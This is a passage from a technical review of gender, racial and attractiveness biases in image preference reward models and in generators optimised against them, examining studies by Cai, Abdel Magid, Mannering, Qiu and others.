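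Differences between generators could also distort the result. According to *Human Preference Score v2*, the two pictures in an HPDv2 pair come from different generators, or one is a photograph. *FestDPO* (2026) lists several generators behind the second version of Pick-a-Pic, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to variants of the newer SDXL. Suppose one generator's pictures beat another's 70% of the time, regardless of who they show, and the better generator draws men 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. Men then win about 58% of the pairs that show a man and a woman, even though the raters don't care about gender.

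### White faces: preference or supply?

Cai and colleagues also report that White people appear in 43.3% of the preferred pictures in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic. They call this a strong preference for White people, but these shares show a preference only if they are higher than the shares among all the pictures raters could choose from. In HPDv2, for example, raters who ignored ethnicity would produce a share of about 43% if White people appeared in 43% of all the pictures, but if they appeared in 60%, the same result would mean that raters tended to avoid them.

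Cai and colleagues do not report ethnicity shares for the rejected pictures. Their table is captioned as the ethnicity distribution across the datasets, so it is unclear whether the numbers cover only chosen pictures.

A large supply of White faces would be enough to explain the numbers. When Cai and colleagues gave two video generators prompts that didn't specify ethnicity, 91% and 83% of the identifiable people were White, and neither generator had gone through preference training. The image generators used for the two datasets may be less skewed toward White people. HPSv2.0 also gave White people the lowest scores of the seven groups, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for White people in HPDv2.

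The supply of pictures can still affect a reward model by limiting what it learns. Southeast Asian people account for 1.4% of the pictures in the HPDv2 count and 0.2% in the Pick-a-Pic count, which is a few dozen pictures at most. With so few examples, raters' choices can do little to correct whatever the encoder associates with this group. PickScore's average score for Southeast Asian people stayed close to CLIP's, but this is weak support because its score for White people, the most common group, did too.

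### Who the raters are

HPDv2 reflects the taste of a small team. *Human Preference Score v2* lists 57 contractors (32 women and 25 men), only seven of whom were 35 or older. Applicants ranked 300 groups of pictures as a test, and checkers compared the rankings with their own choices. Applicants who disagreed with the checkers could still get the job if they explained their decisions well, but the test probably made the team's taste more uniform. The guidelines warn about mistranslated names, so at least some raters read the prompts in machine translation.

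Each group of pictures in the training data was ranked by one person. There were 50 labellers and 107,515 groups, or about 2,150 groups per labeller, so one person's habits can affect about 2% of the data.

The team had more women than men but favored pictures of men, so a simple preference for one's own gender doesn't explain the result. Readers can't check this further because the published dataset doesn't record who made each choice.

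Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic by logging the choices of people who used a web app to generate pictures from their own prompts. The dataset identifies each user by an anonymous code, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these codes to fit separate rewards for the 631 most active users. Researchers could use the same codes to check whether the lean toward women comes from most users or from a few very active ones, but not whether those users are men or women. Some prompts also appear far more often than others. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic.

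The kinds of pictures people wanted to see may also contribute to bias. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that ChatGPT rewrote the user-written prompts for HPDv2 and that filters removed the most explicit ones. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that Pick-a-Pic contains many sexual or otherwise explicit prompts despite moderation, and that generators tuned on PickScore produced more explicit pictures than those tuned on HPSv2, even for harmless prompts. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on a filtered version of Pick-a-Pic, but the filter apparently didn't remove the preference for explicit pictures. If most of these pictures show women, which seems likely, they could have contributed to the lean toward women.

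Newer datasets don't necessarily have more varied raters. The raters for *HPSv3* were 56% female, and 89% were between 18 and 40. The paper presents this as an advantage for capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", which is a questionable goal for a general measure of picture quality.

*CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of whether generated pictures meet cultural expectations, shows that a broader pool of raters is feasible. It used 390 raters in ten countries, with 25 to 83 in each. But the share of women ranged from 22% in Chile to 68% in China, so gender could partly explain differences in ratings between countries.

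### What the raters are asked to judge

Pick-a-Pic asks users to click the picture they personally prefer. Under HPDv2's guidelines, raters should put a more beautiful and realistic picture first even if another fits the prompt better, and should use fit to the prompt to decide only when two pictures are similarly appealing. ImageReward's raters had to judge fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

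Mannering and colleagues tested whether such instructions change how much people favour attractive faces. They recruited 51 participants through Prolific and kept 47 after exclusions. Each participant ranked 20 groups of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

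The main test used only the two real photographs in each group, so that flaws in generated faces could not affect it. For each group, the researchers subtracted each participant's attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from their rating of the higher-ranked one. They then averaged these differences for each participant and tested whether the averages tended to be above zero.

| Question | Test (one-sided) | p-value |
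|---|---|---|
| Do attractive faces rank higher under the fidelity instruction? | Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.0018 |
| Do they rank higher under the aesthetic instruction? | Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.0006 |
| Is the effect larger under the aesthetic instruction? | Mann-Whitney U | 0.028 |

People therefore favoured faces they found attractive even when the task was to judge fidelity. The evidence that this preference differed between the instructions is weaker, because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, although Mannering and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance. The tests don't show how much smaller the effect was under the fidelity instruction.

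Faces that seemed trustworthy also tended to rank higher, with weaker evidence, while familiar faces did not. Neither result differed significantly between the instructions.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, a weakness that Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just ranked a face highest may rate it as more attractive to be consistent. About nine people saw each set of pictures, so the researchers could check this by replacing each participant's ratings with the average rating from the other participants who saw the same set.

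The photographs may also differ in quality. None in the study was labeled "blurry", and a detector of AI-generated pictures rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 groups, which supports the assumption that the real photographs look more realistic. But the main test compares two real photographs, and the more attractive person may also have had better lighting or a better photographer. The two people can also differ in age and gender, so part of the effect could be a preference for young or female faces.

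The study suggests that wording is one reason ImageReward's scores depend less on attractiveness than those of other preference models. However, ImageReward's raters also wrote descriptions and gave numerical ratings before they ranked the pictures, which probably slowed them down. In the user study, people who took longer showed less attractiveness bias, but this trend was not statistically significant. Researchers would have to vary both wording and time in the same study to separate their effects.

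This experiment used no encoder, so human choices alone are enough to produce an attractiveness bias. Plain CLIP's scores depended far less on attractiveness than those of PickScore and HPSv2.1, so the bias in these two reward models more likely comes from the human ratings than from the encoder.

### Training on opposite labels

Cai and colleagues directly tested whether choices can determine the direction of a gender bias, using their two reward models with artificial labels. The labels always favoured the man's picture for one model and the woman's for the other. For each of 294 combinations of activity and ethnic group, they paired each of 100 pictures of men with each of 100 pictures of women, making the 2.94 million comparisons. The prompts said only "person", so neither picture matched the prompt better. The additional pairs without faces came from HPDv2.

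The gaps are similar across the seven ethnic groups. They average +1.53 for the first model, with a range from +1.43 to +1.63, and −0.74 for the second, with a range from −0.63 to −0.88.

This is much stronger evidence than the counts from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic because only the gender labels differed here, while those two datasets differ in their pictures, prompts and raters as well as in the raters' choices. Chance variation between two training runs could explain some of the difference of 2.27 standard deviations, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

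Cai and colleagues next tuned a video generator, a fast version of VideoCrafter2, on each reward model. They trained it for 200 steps to raise the reward of its frames while it continued to learn from ordinary videos. Then they generated ten videos for each of the 294 combinations, with prompts that named the ethnic group but not the gender. Three vision-language models classified the people in the videos. The bias score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total.

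| Generator | Bias score | Share of men | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 90% | 9.2 |
| Tuned on the model that prefers men | 0.96 | 98% | 47 |
| Tuned on the model that prefers women | 0.31 | 65% | 1.9 |

The bias score rose by only 0.16 in one case and fell by 0.50 in the other, partly because a generator that already draws 90% men can't draw many more. The two effects are almost equal when measured in odds, since one tuning multiplied the number of men per woman by 5.1 and the other divided it by 4.9. Odds are also easier to compare with theory, which predicts that a constant reward gap multiplies the odds by a constant factor.

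The generator tuned to favour women still drew almost two men for every woman, because it had favoured men so strongly before tuning. The share of men also varied by ethnic group, from 55% for East Asian people to 70% for Black people.

### What the encoder could still contribute

Because both reward models started from the same encoder, the experiment can't measure how much the choice of encoder matters. It does suggest that something other than the labels had an effect. If only the labels mattered, the two gaps would be equal in size and opposite in sign, such as +1.14 and −1.14. The actual gaps, +1.53 and −0.74, are both shifted towards men by about 0.39.

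CLIP's own score gap was −0.07, so it does not by itself explain the extra 0.39. The extra could come from how the encoder represents men and women, from chance, or from the pairs without faces. HPDv2's raters labeled those pairs, and their choices may have trained both models to give higher scores to a kind of lighting or composition that is more common in the pictures of men.

A third model trained on random gender labels would help to separate these explanations. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral model because they expected a neutral reward to reinforce the generator's existing preference for men. But the theory of optimisation under a penalty predicts that a reward with no gap between men and women leaves their shares unchanged. A neutral model would therefore be little use for correcting a generator, but it would be a valuable control.

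The artificial labels also gave a much stronger signal about gender than ordinary ratings do. They never contradicted each other, and about 85% of the training pairs compared a man with a woman. In HPDv2, the comparisons that Cai and colleagues could use make up less than 4% of the data, and only some of those compare a man with a woman. Portraits and other scenes add to the signal, but it is still much weaker, so the encoder's associations have a better chance of surviving. No set of labels could teach a model to prefer one gender if its encoder didn't distinguish them and training couldn't add the distinction.

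Evidence that the starting model matters comes from language models. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Switching to a different preference dataset had little effect. They also found a large gap between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, roughly as many as PickScore or HPSv2.0 used. That pair was trained with a term that preserves the base model's abilities, and the term may also have preserved its values.

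*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of language reward models, found evidence of both influences. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even after accounting for training data. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an open family of language models, also had a stronger preference for Tulu's text.

| Comparison | Starting model | Preference data | Finding |
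|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, opposite labels | Same | Different | Labels reverse the gender gap |
| Christian and colleagues | Different | Same | Differences between base models persist |
| *RewardBench 2* | Different | Different | Both have an effect |

An experiment that combines the first two designs is still missing for image reward models. Researchers could take two encoders with different gender gaps and train each on the same two sets of realistic ratings, one leaning slightly toward men and the other slightly toward women. They could then measure the encoder's contribution by comparing models trained on the same ratings, and the raters' contribution by comparing models built on the same encoder. Repeating this with datasets of different sizes would show how many comparisons it takes for the ratings to outweigh the encoder.

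## Experiments that optimise pictures and generators against a reward

When developers use a reward model's score as a target, a score gap between two groups can change who appears in a picture. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" does not specify race or gender, so a program searching for a higher score can change both. Abdel Magid and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Mannering and colleagues all ran such searches with reward models that they had also tested on sets of pictures. In all three studies the people shown changed, though not always as the score gaps would predict.

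### Changing the starting noise

An image generator starts from random noise, and the noise settles much of what the prompt leaves open, such as the doctor's face. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, keep the generator fixed and search for noise that gives a higher-scoring picture:

1. Draw random noise and generate a picture for the prompt.
2. Score the picture with one or more reward models.
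3. Calculate how a small change to each value in the noise would change the score.
4. Move the noise a short step in the direction that raises the score, and generate again.

After 50 rounds, the program keeps the best-scoring picture from the whole search. With $\varepsilon$ for the noise, $p$ for the prompt, $G$ for the generator and $R_i$ for the reward models, each round computes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon + \eta\, \nabla_\varepsilon \Big[ K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(G(\varepsilon, p), p) \Big]$$

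The step size is $\eta$, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much each reward model counts. The term $K$ keeps the noise realistic:

$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

$K$ is largest when the noise vector has length $\sqrt{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of values in it, and random noise nearly always has about that length. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the generator SD-Turbo starts from 16,384 values, so the best length is about 128. But because $K$ depends only on length, it doesn't keep the noise near its starting direction, so the search can end with a picture of a different person.

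The third step is difficult for ordinary generators because they remove noise over dozens of steps, and the calculated effects tend to explode or vanish along the way. Eyring and colleagues therefore use generators that make a picture in a single step. They also add up four rewards (HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP) so that the search is less likely to exploit the flaws of any one.

They found that pictures made from different noise for the same prompt became *less* alike after optimisation. For SD-Turbo, the average similarity, measured with the image network DINO, fell from 0.77 to 0.71. But this measure compares whole pictures, so the backgrounds and poses could vary more while the people become more alike in race or gender.

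### Changing the generator's weights

Reward fine-tuning adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ instead of the noise. The aim is to maximise the average reward over many prompts and noise samples:

$$\max_\theta\; \text{mean}_{p,\,\varepsilon}\; R(G_\theta(\varepsilon, p), p)$$

The program generates pictures, scores them, calculates how each weight affected the scores, and changes the weights to raise the scores. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains that a network that predicts human preferences provides a gradient, which the preferences themselves do not.

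*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, a method of this kind. The full version backpropagates the reward gradient through every denoising step. DRaFT-K uses less compute because it backpropagates through only the last K steps. AlignProp, developed at about the same time, works in much the same way.

Noise optimisation changes one picture at a time, whereas fine-tuning changes every picture the generator makes afterwards. In these basic forms, neither method includes the KL penalty from the theory of reward optimisation, so the formula for the penalised optimum only roughly describes what they do.

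### Sexualised pictures of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied ReNO to three one-step generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α). They used one reward at a time for 100 steps, a harsher test than Eyring and colleagues' 50 steps with four rewards combined. Combining rewards might weaken some biases, but not those that the rewards share.

For the first experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts cover 504 combinations of two genders, six racial groups and 35 everyday situations, including simpler versions that leave some of these out. A classifier then sorted each picture into one of four levels of sexual content, and the researchers counted every level above "neutral" as sexualised, including "low".

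PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With PixArt-α, the increase was as high as 25 points.

A larger increase in percentage points can be a smaller increase in proportion. Suppose 10% of the women's pictures and 2% of the men's were sexualised at the start. The rates would then rise to 29% and 9%, almost tripling for women but growing four and a half times for men. The increase in points still matters more for users, because it determines how many additional sexualised pictures they get.

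Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may also be more likely to flag a woman than a man in similar clothes. They therefore also measured bare skin as a share of the visible person, not counting the face as skin. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The two measures agree despite having different weaknesses, so classifier error probably does not explain the whole gap.

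PickScore's training data is a plausible cause, since Pick-a-Pic contains many explicit prompts. CLIP produced a smaller increase than PickScore, which also suggests that preference training contributed more than the encoder. However, the experiment didn't give the two rewards the same strength, so their effects aren't strictly comparable.

### From non-White to White

The second experiment used prompts that name an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to see whether optimisation preserved the group shown in the starting picture, for example Black women. Generators rarely draw some groups for such prompts, so the researchers had to search for noise that produced them.

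They used the generator FLUX to make three reference pictures for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. Then they adjusted the noise to make the one-step generator's picture resemble the references, as measured by CLIP. The first 200 steps used a prompt that named the gender, and the next 200 used the neutral prompt. This search sometimes failed, particularly for groups that the generator rarely drew in a given occupation, so the groups had unequal numbers of pictures.

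From this noise, they ran ReNO and compared the perceived race before and after. The shares of non-White pictures that became White were:

| Reward | Became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures that started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. More than 39% of the women became men when the pictures were optimised against ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

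These results fit the matched-image test, in which HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest. But the order of the three rewards is less certain than it looks in the table. The weights, which were 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP, partly make up for different score scales, but they don't guarantee that each reward changes the noise equally strongly.

### Did the person change, or only the label?

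Abdel Magid and colleagues identified race with CLIP itself, by comparing each picture with the average embedding of real portraits for each race. An optimiser that makes pictures brighter or more polished might move them closer to the White average without changing anyone's face. The researchers rejected skin tone as a measure because lighting affected it so strongly, but lighting may also affect CLIP embeddings.

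Two results count against this being the main explanation. If CLIP's double role as reward and labeller caused most of the shift, the shift should be strongest when CLIP is the reward, but it was weakest there. ImageReward shares no weights with CLIP, yet optimising for it turned more than twice as many non-White pictures White.

Random labelling errors couldn't produce the larger numbers either. Suppose the method mistakes a non-White person for a White one 20% of the time, independently before and after optimisation. Then about 20% of the pictures with a non-White label would change to White even if nobody's appearance changed. That would be a large part of CLIP's 36%, but not of HPS's 89%. Lighting or style could still affect the labels systematically, and people could test for this by labelling a sample of the pictures without knowing which had been optimised.

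The other two studies do not use CLIP labels. Mannering and colleagues use a classifier trained on FairFace. Cai and colleagues take a majority vote of three vision-language models and compare it with the judgements of three researchers on 400 videos. The correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. The models agreed with the researchers' majority on 99.0% of the videos for gender and 83.3% for ethnicity.

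This check is useful but somewhat lenient, because Cai and colleagues verified whether a video showed the attribute in its prompt, which can produce more agreement than labelling it without a suggested answer. They also recalculated their bias measures using only videos on which people and models agreed, and the results hardly changed. The gender labels seem reliable enough to detect changes of several percentage points, but the ethnicity labels are much less reliable for small groups.

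### Did the picture only return to the default?

A second objection concerns the search for the starting noise. Suppose a generator draws a White person for 90% of neutral prompts. Noise that produces a Black doctor is then unusual, and moving away from it in almost any direction might bring back a White doctor. If optimisation replaced the searched noise with fresh random noise, 90% of the pictures would show a White doctor, whatever the doctor's race at the start. This looks very much like the result for HPS.

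Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the objective, so that the same procedure lowered the reward. At the first step, the reward's effect on the noise is equally large but in the opposite direction. If any disturbance were enough to turn the pictures White, the reversed runs should do it too. Instead, Black, Latino and Asian people kept their labels more often than under normal optimisation. The direction in which the noise changes therefore matters.

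The reversed runs don't rule out a subtler version of the objection. Reward models generally give higher scores to clean, typical pictures, and a generator's typical doctor may be White. Raising the score could then bring back the White doctor even if race had no effect on the score itself. Lowering it could spoil the picture with blur or odd colours without changing the person.

A return to a White default can't explain why reversed optimisation with HPS and ImageReward also changed more people who weren't Black into people labelled Black. Darker pictures might explain it if the CLIP labels respond to lighting. The two objections are therefore stronger together than separately, and checking the labels of the reversed runs would be especially valuable.

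A neutral reward would provide another control. Abdel Magid and colleagues defined one called "Incompression", which depends only on the amount of fine detail in a picture. But they give no race results for it in the text of the main paper or the supplement. Their descriptions of the reward also conflict, because the main paper describes it as increasing fine detail, while the formula in the supplement rewards pictures with less.

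The search for unusual noise would explain most of HPS's effect if the neutral reward also turned 80% of non-White pictures White, but little of it if the neutral reward turned only 10% White. Random steps of the same length as HPS's would be an even better control, because they would change the noise just as much without favouring any kind of picture.

The reversed runs make it likely that HPS and ImageReward push pictures towards White people. The 89% and 76% figures are probably too high as estimates of the reward models' own effect, though, because some pictures would have changed to show White people anyway.

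### Gender in a fine-tuned video generator

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a generator instead of searching for noise. They used the same generator (a fast version of VideoCrafter2), gender-neutral prompts and bias score as in their experiment with opposite labels, but with three existing reward models.

| Reward used for tuning | Reward's gap on FLUX pictures | Bias score | Share of men | Men per woman |
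|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | | 0.80 | 90% | 9.2 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 (favours men) | 0.91 | 96% | 22 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 (favours women) | 0.23 | 61% | 1.6 |
| PickScore | −0.12 (favours women) | 0.37 | 69% | 2.2 |

All three changes are statistically significant. Making the generator faster was not the main cause, since VideoCrafter2's bias score was 0.76 in its original version and 0.80 in the faster one. The encoder doesn't explain the differences between the rewards, because HPSv2.0 and PickScore started from the same CLIP model but moved the same generator in opposite directions.

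Cai and colleagues conclude that the generator largely inherits the direction and size of its bias from the reward model. This holds on average for direction, but not for size. HPSv2.0 multiplied the number of men per woman by 2.4, while HPSv2.1 divided it by 5.8, even though its score gap was a sixth the size of HPSv2.0's. HPSv2.1 also had a stronger effect than the reward model with a gap of −0.74 that Cai and colleagues had deliberately trained to favour women.

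Score scales may explain part of this. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations, but the optimiser uses raw scores. Version 2.1 spreads its raw scores more widely, with a gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL Refiner about seven times as large as under version 2.0. If the training settings were otherwise the same, a change in the picture could affect the reward much more under version 2.1.

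But scale can't explain the results for separate ethnic groups, where the generator sometimes shifted in the opposite direction to PickScore's preference. On FLUX pictures, PickScore favoured Indian men over Indian women by 0.15. Tuning on PickScore nevertheless moved the generator strongly towards Indian women, lowering the bias score from 0.86 to 0.25. PickScore's strongest preference for women was among Latino people, with a gap of −0.35, but the bias score for that group fell the least, from 0.87 to 0.72.

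A likely reason is that the matched-image test compares finished pictures of men and women, while fine-tuning makes many small changes to the frames that one generator produces. Changes such as smoother skin or softer light can gradually make a face look more feminine. PickScore's scores do rise with attractiveness, youth and lipstick when an editor changes one face at a time.

Two existing pairs of video generators also show that a reward model doesn't have a fixed effect. InstructVideo, tuned with HPSv2.0, had a bias score of 0.53, not significantly different from its base model's 0.48. T2V-Turbo, tuned with HPSv2.1 and two video-text models, moved towards men, from 0.76 to 0.83. In Cai and colleagues' own experiment, HPSv2.1 alone had moved a closely related generator strongly towards women. The additional rewards may have outweighed HPSv2.1, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

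### Ethnicity and stability in the videos

To measure ethnicity, Cai and colleagues used prompts that described the subject only as "a person". They again defined each group's deviation as its share minus 1/7. HPSv2.0 seems to have reduced the deviation for White people from 0.64 to 0.37, and HPSv2.1 to 0.43.

These numbers can't all follow the definition. No share can be below zero, so no deviation can be below −0.14, yet the table contains values as low as −0.43. The deviations in each row add up to zero, which suggests that the researchers divided by the number of groups that *appeared* in that generator's videos. Adding the right baseline back gives the actual shares:

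| Reward used for tuning | Published deviation for White people | Groups that appeared | White share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.64 | 4 | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.37 | 2 | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.43 | 2 | 93% |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 5 | 88% |

A second table in the same paper lists different deviations for some of these generators, but the same calculation gives shares within half a percentage point of these. The apparent improvement was therefore mostly a result of the changing baseline. With HPSv2.0, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared at all. (The same correction raises the White share for the untuned generators ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 from 91% and 83% to about 97% and 89%.)

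Cai and colleagues also calculated the chance that two random videos show people from different ethnic groups. It stayed between about 0.09 and 0.15, and none of the changes was significant. They describe PickScore as producing the most balanced results and HPSv2.1 as greatly reducing the representation of Latino people. The difference in balance is too small to support the first claim. They base the second claim on a value of −0.4352, which is the change in the gender score for Latino people, not the change in their representation.

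The ethnicity labels differed from human judgements in about 17% of the validation videos, which is more than the combined share of all non-White people in any row of the table. Small changes in the ethnic mix could therefore be labelling errors, and the experiment provides no good evidence that tuning changed the mix in either direction. A reward favouring White people could have raised their share by at most 11 percentage points, because the generator already drew so many of them.

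Tuning did make the people look more consistent within each video. Cai and colleagues labelled 16 frames per video and checked whether all the labels agreed:

| Reward used for tuning | Same gender in all frames | Same ethnicity in all frames |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

They argue that this makes bias more persistent, because a stereotyped video no longer switches between identities. That may be true of HPSv2.0, but consistency isn't a bias in itself. It also increased with HPSv2.1 and PickScore, which brought the numbers of men and women closer together. Clearer faces alone would make the labels more consistent.

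### Attractive faces despite the prompt

Mannering and colleagues tested whether optimisation could override an explicit request. They gave three one-step generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 for 20 steps on 5,000 pictures per generator. A network trained on ratings of real photographs estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo, which followed the prompt less well to begin with. HPSv2.1 scored the pictures against the full prompt, so pictures that matched it better should have had less attractive faces. Its scores rose anyway. For PixArt-α, the average score went from 0.284 to 0.348, an increase of about seven times the original standard deviation.

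The attractiveness network agreed with binary human labels 81% of the time on faces it had not seen in training. Optimisation also removes picture flaws, and the network may score cleaner pictures as more attractive. This would inflate the increase, but a change from 0.15 to 0.87 seems too large for picture quality to explain all of it.

The researchers also ran 50 optimisation steps on 100 pictures for each of three prompts: an unattractive face, a face, and an attractive face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three. Most faces kept their perceived gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose age group changed became younger.

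This experiment avoids the problem with searched noise because every picture started from ordinary random noise. If optimisation only redrew the pictures at random, about as many people would change from male to female as from female to male, whatever the original mix. For example, a generator that draws 90% women would turn 9% of all pictures from women into men and 9% from men into women. The split of 61 to 3 is therefore strong evidence that HPSv2.1 pushes faces towards women. The same comparison was impossible for race because the classifier labelled every face White both before and after optimisation.

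Mannering and colleagues found similar changes when they fine-tuned generators. They applied AlignProp with HPSv2.1 to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DRaFT with PickScore to a small generator trained on celebrity photographs. Over three rounds of training, predicted attractiveness tended to rise in both. For the celebrity generator, they compared 1,000 pairs of faces, each pair made from the same noise before and after tuning. The faces generally became younger and more female, and non-White faces often became White.

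The race result supports Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding without relying on CLIP labels or searched noise. But if a generator draws mostly White faces, tuning that only redrew faces at random would also turn many non-White faces White. The result is evidence of a push towards White faces only if fewer faces changed from White to non-White.

*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports overly feminised pictures from a generator tuned on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, for prompts that didn't mention gender. The developers suspected that stereotypes in the dataset were the cause. They don't give a count of these pictures, but the observation fits the results for PickScore.

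### When optimisation amplifies a bias and when it offsets one

The outcome depends on the generator's existing bias as well as the reward's. HPSv2.0 amplified the video generator's bias because both favoured men, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore reduced it because they favoured women. The same bias towards women made portraits more female in Mannering and colleagues' experiments, where the generators didn't start with a strong bias towards men.

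More optimisation against a reward that offsets a bias can overshoot, because the reward isn't a measure of balance. Tuning on HPSv2.1 divided the number of men per woman by 5.8. If a second round had the same effect, the share of men would fall from 61% to about 22%. The first round would leave about 15% men if the generator had started with equal numbers of men and women.

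## Tests of automated evaluators and AI judges

Developers use scores to steer generators and to compare them. These scores come from similarity metrics, vision-language models or human votes, and an encoder's bias could enter each in a different way.

Similarity metrics such as CLIPScore pass on the encoder's bias, as in the retrieval experiments of Ghate and colleagues. A vision-language model that answers questions about a picture usually contains an image encoder too, but its language model can add its own associations.

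Leaderboards such as LMArena rank generators by people's votes, without an encoder, so an encoder's bias could affect the ranking only through the competing generators. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight generators on LMArena's leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through preference training, three had not, and the documentation was unclear about the other five. Some of that training may have used CLIP-based reward models.

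### CLIPScore and gendered captions

Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of bias in CLIPScore in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*. They collected 92,049 pictures of men and women, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects, and paired each picture with two captions from a template. The good caption named the right gender, as in "a man who is a nurse", and the bad caption changed only the gender word. They also supplied a reference sentence, such as "a photo of a man who is a nurse", for metrics that compare a caption with a human-written one.

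Qiu and colleagues counted a metric as right about a picture if it scored the correct caption higher than the incorrect one, and called a concept biased if the metric was right significantly more often for one gender. For CLIPScore, 51.8% of the professions, 61.5% of the activities and 51.3% of the objects were biased, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For one picture of a male nurse, CLIPScore gave the correct caption 0.670 and the incorrect one 0.712.

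Some of these differences don't follow gender stereotypes. Of the concepts the paper lists as biased, CLIPScore was more accurate about women for 69 and about men for 32. The 69 include "hairdresser" and "secretary", but also "surgeon", "soldier" and "gun". A general tendency to score the word "woman" slightly higher would explain some of this. So would pictures that make one gender harder to recognise, for example if miners wear helmets.

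Five word-overlap metrics, including BLEU-4 and CIDEr, showed no bias on any concept. The test guaranteed this result, because the metrics only compare the caption with the reference, and the reference always contained the right gender word. In ordinary use, these metrics would repeat any mistakes in the references.

Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore also reduced the share of biased concepts to zero, for the same reason. For the male nurse, CIDEr scored the right caption 4.01 higher than the wrong one, a margin nearly a hundred times larger than CLIPScore's in the other direction. The sum still grades captions well, with a correlation with expert judgements of 0.538, compared with 0.515 for CLIPScore and 0.439 for CIDEr. But it can't remove the bias from grading generated pictures when the prompt is just "a nurse", because no gender word is the right one.

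### Training a captioner on the biased metric

Qiu and colleagues then used CLIPScore to train FIBER, a captioning model. FIBER wrote five captions for each picture, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Test pictures | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after | Gender errors before | Gender errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own collection | 69.7 | 72.7 | 6.3% | 6.8% |
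| COCO, a standard captioning dataset | 75.4 | 77.6 | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The increase in errors on the first collection is statistically significant, but it amounts to only five more wrong captions per thousand. The paper also describes the COCO increase as significant, but its table does not mark it as such, and the two confidence intervals largely overlap (0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%). The COCO error rate was 1.2% after training on CIDEr and 1.3% after training on the sum. These differences are too small to rank the rewards.

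The trained captioner could make more gender errors without becoming less accurate. If it wrote "man" or "woman" where it had previously written "person", it would get more genders wrong and also more right. The study's evidence that CLIPScore is biased is therefore much stronger than its evidence that training on CLIPScore amplifies the bias.

### MJ-Bench

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP, reward models and vision-language models as judges of generated pictures. For the bias test, they edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary the person's age, race, gender, nationality and religion. The vision-language models rated how likely the person was to have the occupation or education. An unbiased judge should give every version of a picture the same score, so the main measure is the share of pairs of versions whose scores differ by less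 than a set threshold.

| Judge | Pairs with nearly equal scores | Picks the picture that fits the prompt (ties count as wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 61.4% | 32.4% |
| PickScore | 31.0% | 58.8% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0% | 47.3% |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4V | 79.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini Ultra | 55.6% | 67.2% |
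| Claude 3 Opus | 57.7% | 57.1% |

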